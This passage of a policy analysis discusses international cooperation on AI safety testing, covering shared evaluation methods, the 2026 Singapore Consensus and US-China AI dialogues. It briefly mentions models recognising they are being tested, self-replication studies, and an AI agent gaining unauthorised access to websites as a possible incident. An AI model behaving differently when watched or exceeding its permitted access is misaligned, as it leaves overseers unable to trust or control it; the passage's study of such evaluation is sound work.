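If each country kept its biology tasks secret, the others could not tell whether a low score came from a weak model or a badly written marking program. The three institutes found the faults in the 2024 exercise only by reading one another's code and transcripts. A sensible compromise would be for the countries to agree on methods using harmless tasks with the same structure, then run their sensitive tasks separately and share only their settings and broad findings. Partners would still have to trust those findings, but they would know that the teams could get matching results on the harmless tasks.

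Training to the test is easier to manage, because participants could keep some tasks private and check whether models do much better on the shared ones. This would make inflated scores easier to spot, though it would not prevent the training.

Elicitation is the hardest part of the objection to answer, because methods that draw more ability out of a model in a test can also make it more useful to an attacker or a competitor. But much of this knowledge is already public. The Shanghai laboratory could use Inspect without joining anything, and the network's 2026 guidance includes step-by-step instructions for outside evaluators on improving elicitation. Sharing ordinary test settings would therefore add little risk, but institutes could reasonably keep custom software for breaking into networks to themselves.

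The risk of sabotage depends on how participants divide the work. Singapore ran the main fraud and leakage tests centrally and sent the results to the other institutes for marking, which saved effort but required the other institutes to trust one operator. In the cyber strand, several institutes ran their own tests. Rivals would probably prefer this arrangement, despite the extra computing power it needs, because each side can inspect the software and keep control of its own machines.

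### What has already changed hands

The broadest technical exchange so far is about research priorities. In May 2026 Singapore brought together developers, academics and government evaluators. The resulting report, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Its 14-member steering committee included five people from Chinese institutions or Concordia AI: Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua, Andrew Yao, the Shanghai laboratory's director Zhou Bowen, and Concordia's founder Brian Tse. Oskar Galeev of Concordia was the third lead writer.

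The other contributors included people who carry out or oversee tests. Pan Xudong, who led Fudan's self-replication studies, took part along with staff from the Shanghai laboratory and CAICT. Staff from UK AISI, the European AI Office and the Japanese and Korean institutes also took part. All contributed as individuals, so they did not commit their employers to anything.

They agreed on an agenda that covers several gaps in Chinese testing. It calls for uplift studies with practical thresholds, harder cyber tests, tests of what open-weight models can do after someone retrains them for harm, and evaluations that still work when a model recognises that it is being tested. A companion report collects developers' methods for managing agents, such as limiting their permissions and making sure that people can interrupt them. The contributors exchanged professional knowledge, but they did not run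 a shared experiment or compare test results.

The meeting also gave Chinese researchers a practical link to the network. Lee Wan Sie, Vanessa Wilfred and Ng En Qi of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority worked on the consensus and are also listed as contributors to the network's agent exercise. Chinese researchers therefore already work with people who know how to organise a joint test, and Singapore would be a natural host for a small one.

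Concordia AI was selected through a public call to take part in the European AI Office's workshop on outside evaluators. It could have used the workshop to describe its practical experience in China and learn what European officials expect of an independent assessor. But an invitation to discuss standards is not evidence that Concordia shared any test methods there.

Talks between the American and Chinese governments have produced less technical exchange. The two sides held a dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, as Bucknall and colleagues note. They discussed AI again during trade talks in September 2026, for the first time under their trade consultation mechanism, according to the Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Days later, the White House announced a separate "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, as reported in Berkowitz's *U.S. and China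 agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

In November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. The quotation comes from *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, but UA.News' *Treasury Secretary Bessent announces US-China dialogue on AI* describes the same plan, citing The Hindu.

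Both governments would bring expertise to joint testing. American officials know more about testing for dangerous capabilities before release, while Chinese regulators have experience making a whole industry complete security assessments before launching public services. The two kinds of knowledge complement each other, since testing does little good unless it measures the right things and developers are required to do it.

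There is no public sign that this exchange has taken place. On 10 November the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, said the two sides had talked at a technical level and heard each other's views but had nothing to announce, according to IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio*. After meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen later that month, Donald Trump announced that they would create "joint guardrails" for AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he did not say what these would be or when they would be negotiated. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent described a more specific agreement that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, but this does not require either country to share a test method.

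A planned channel for reporting serious AI incidents may bring US and Chinese evaluators together sooner than joint testing does. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, suggests in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country could trigger a notification. Both governments would first need companies to report such incidents at home, and would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before they notify each other. Triolo expects the work to need dedicated technical staff, perhaps in existing safety institutions. Those staff would have to reconstruct an agent's actions from its logs, which is also one of the main skills in evaluating agents.
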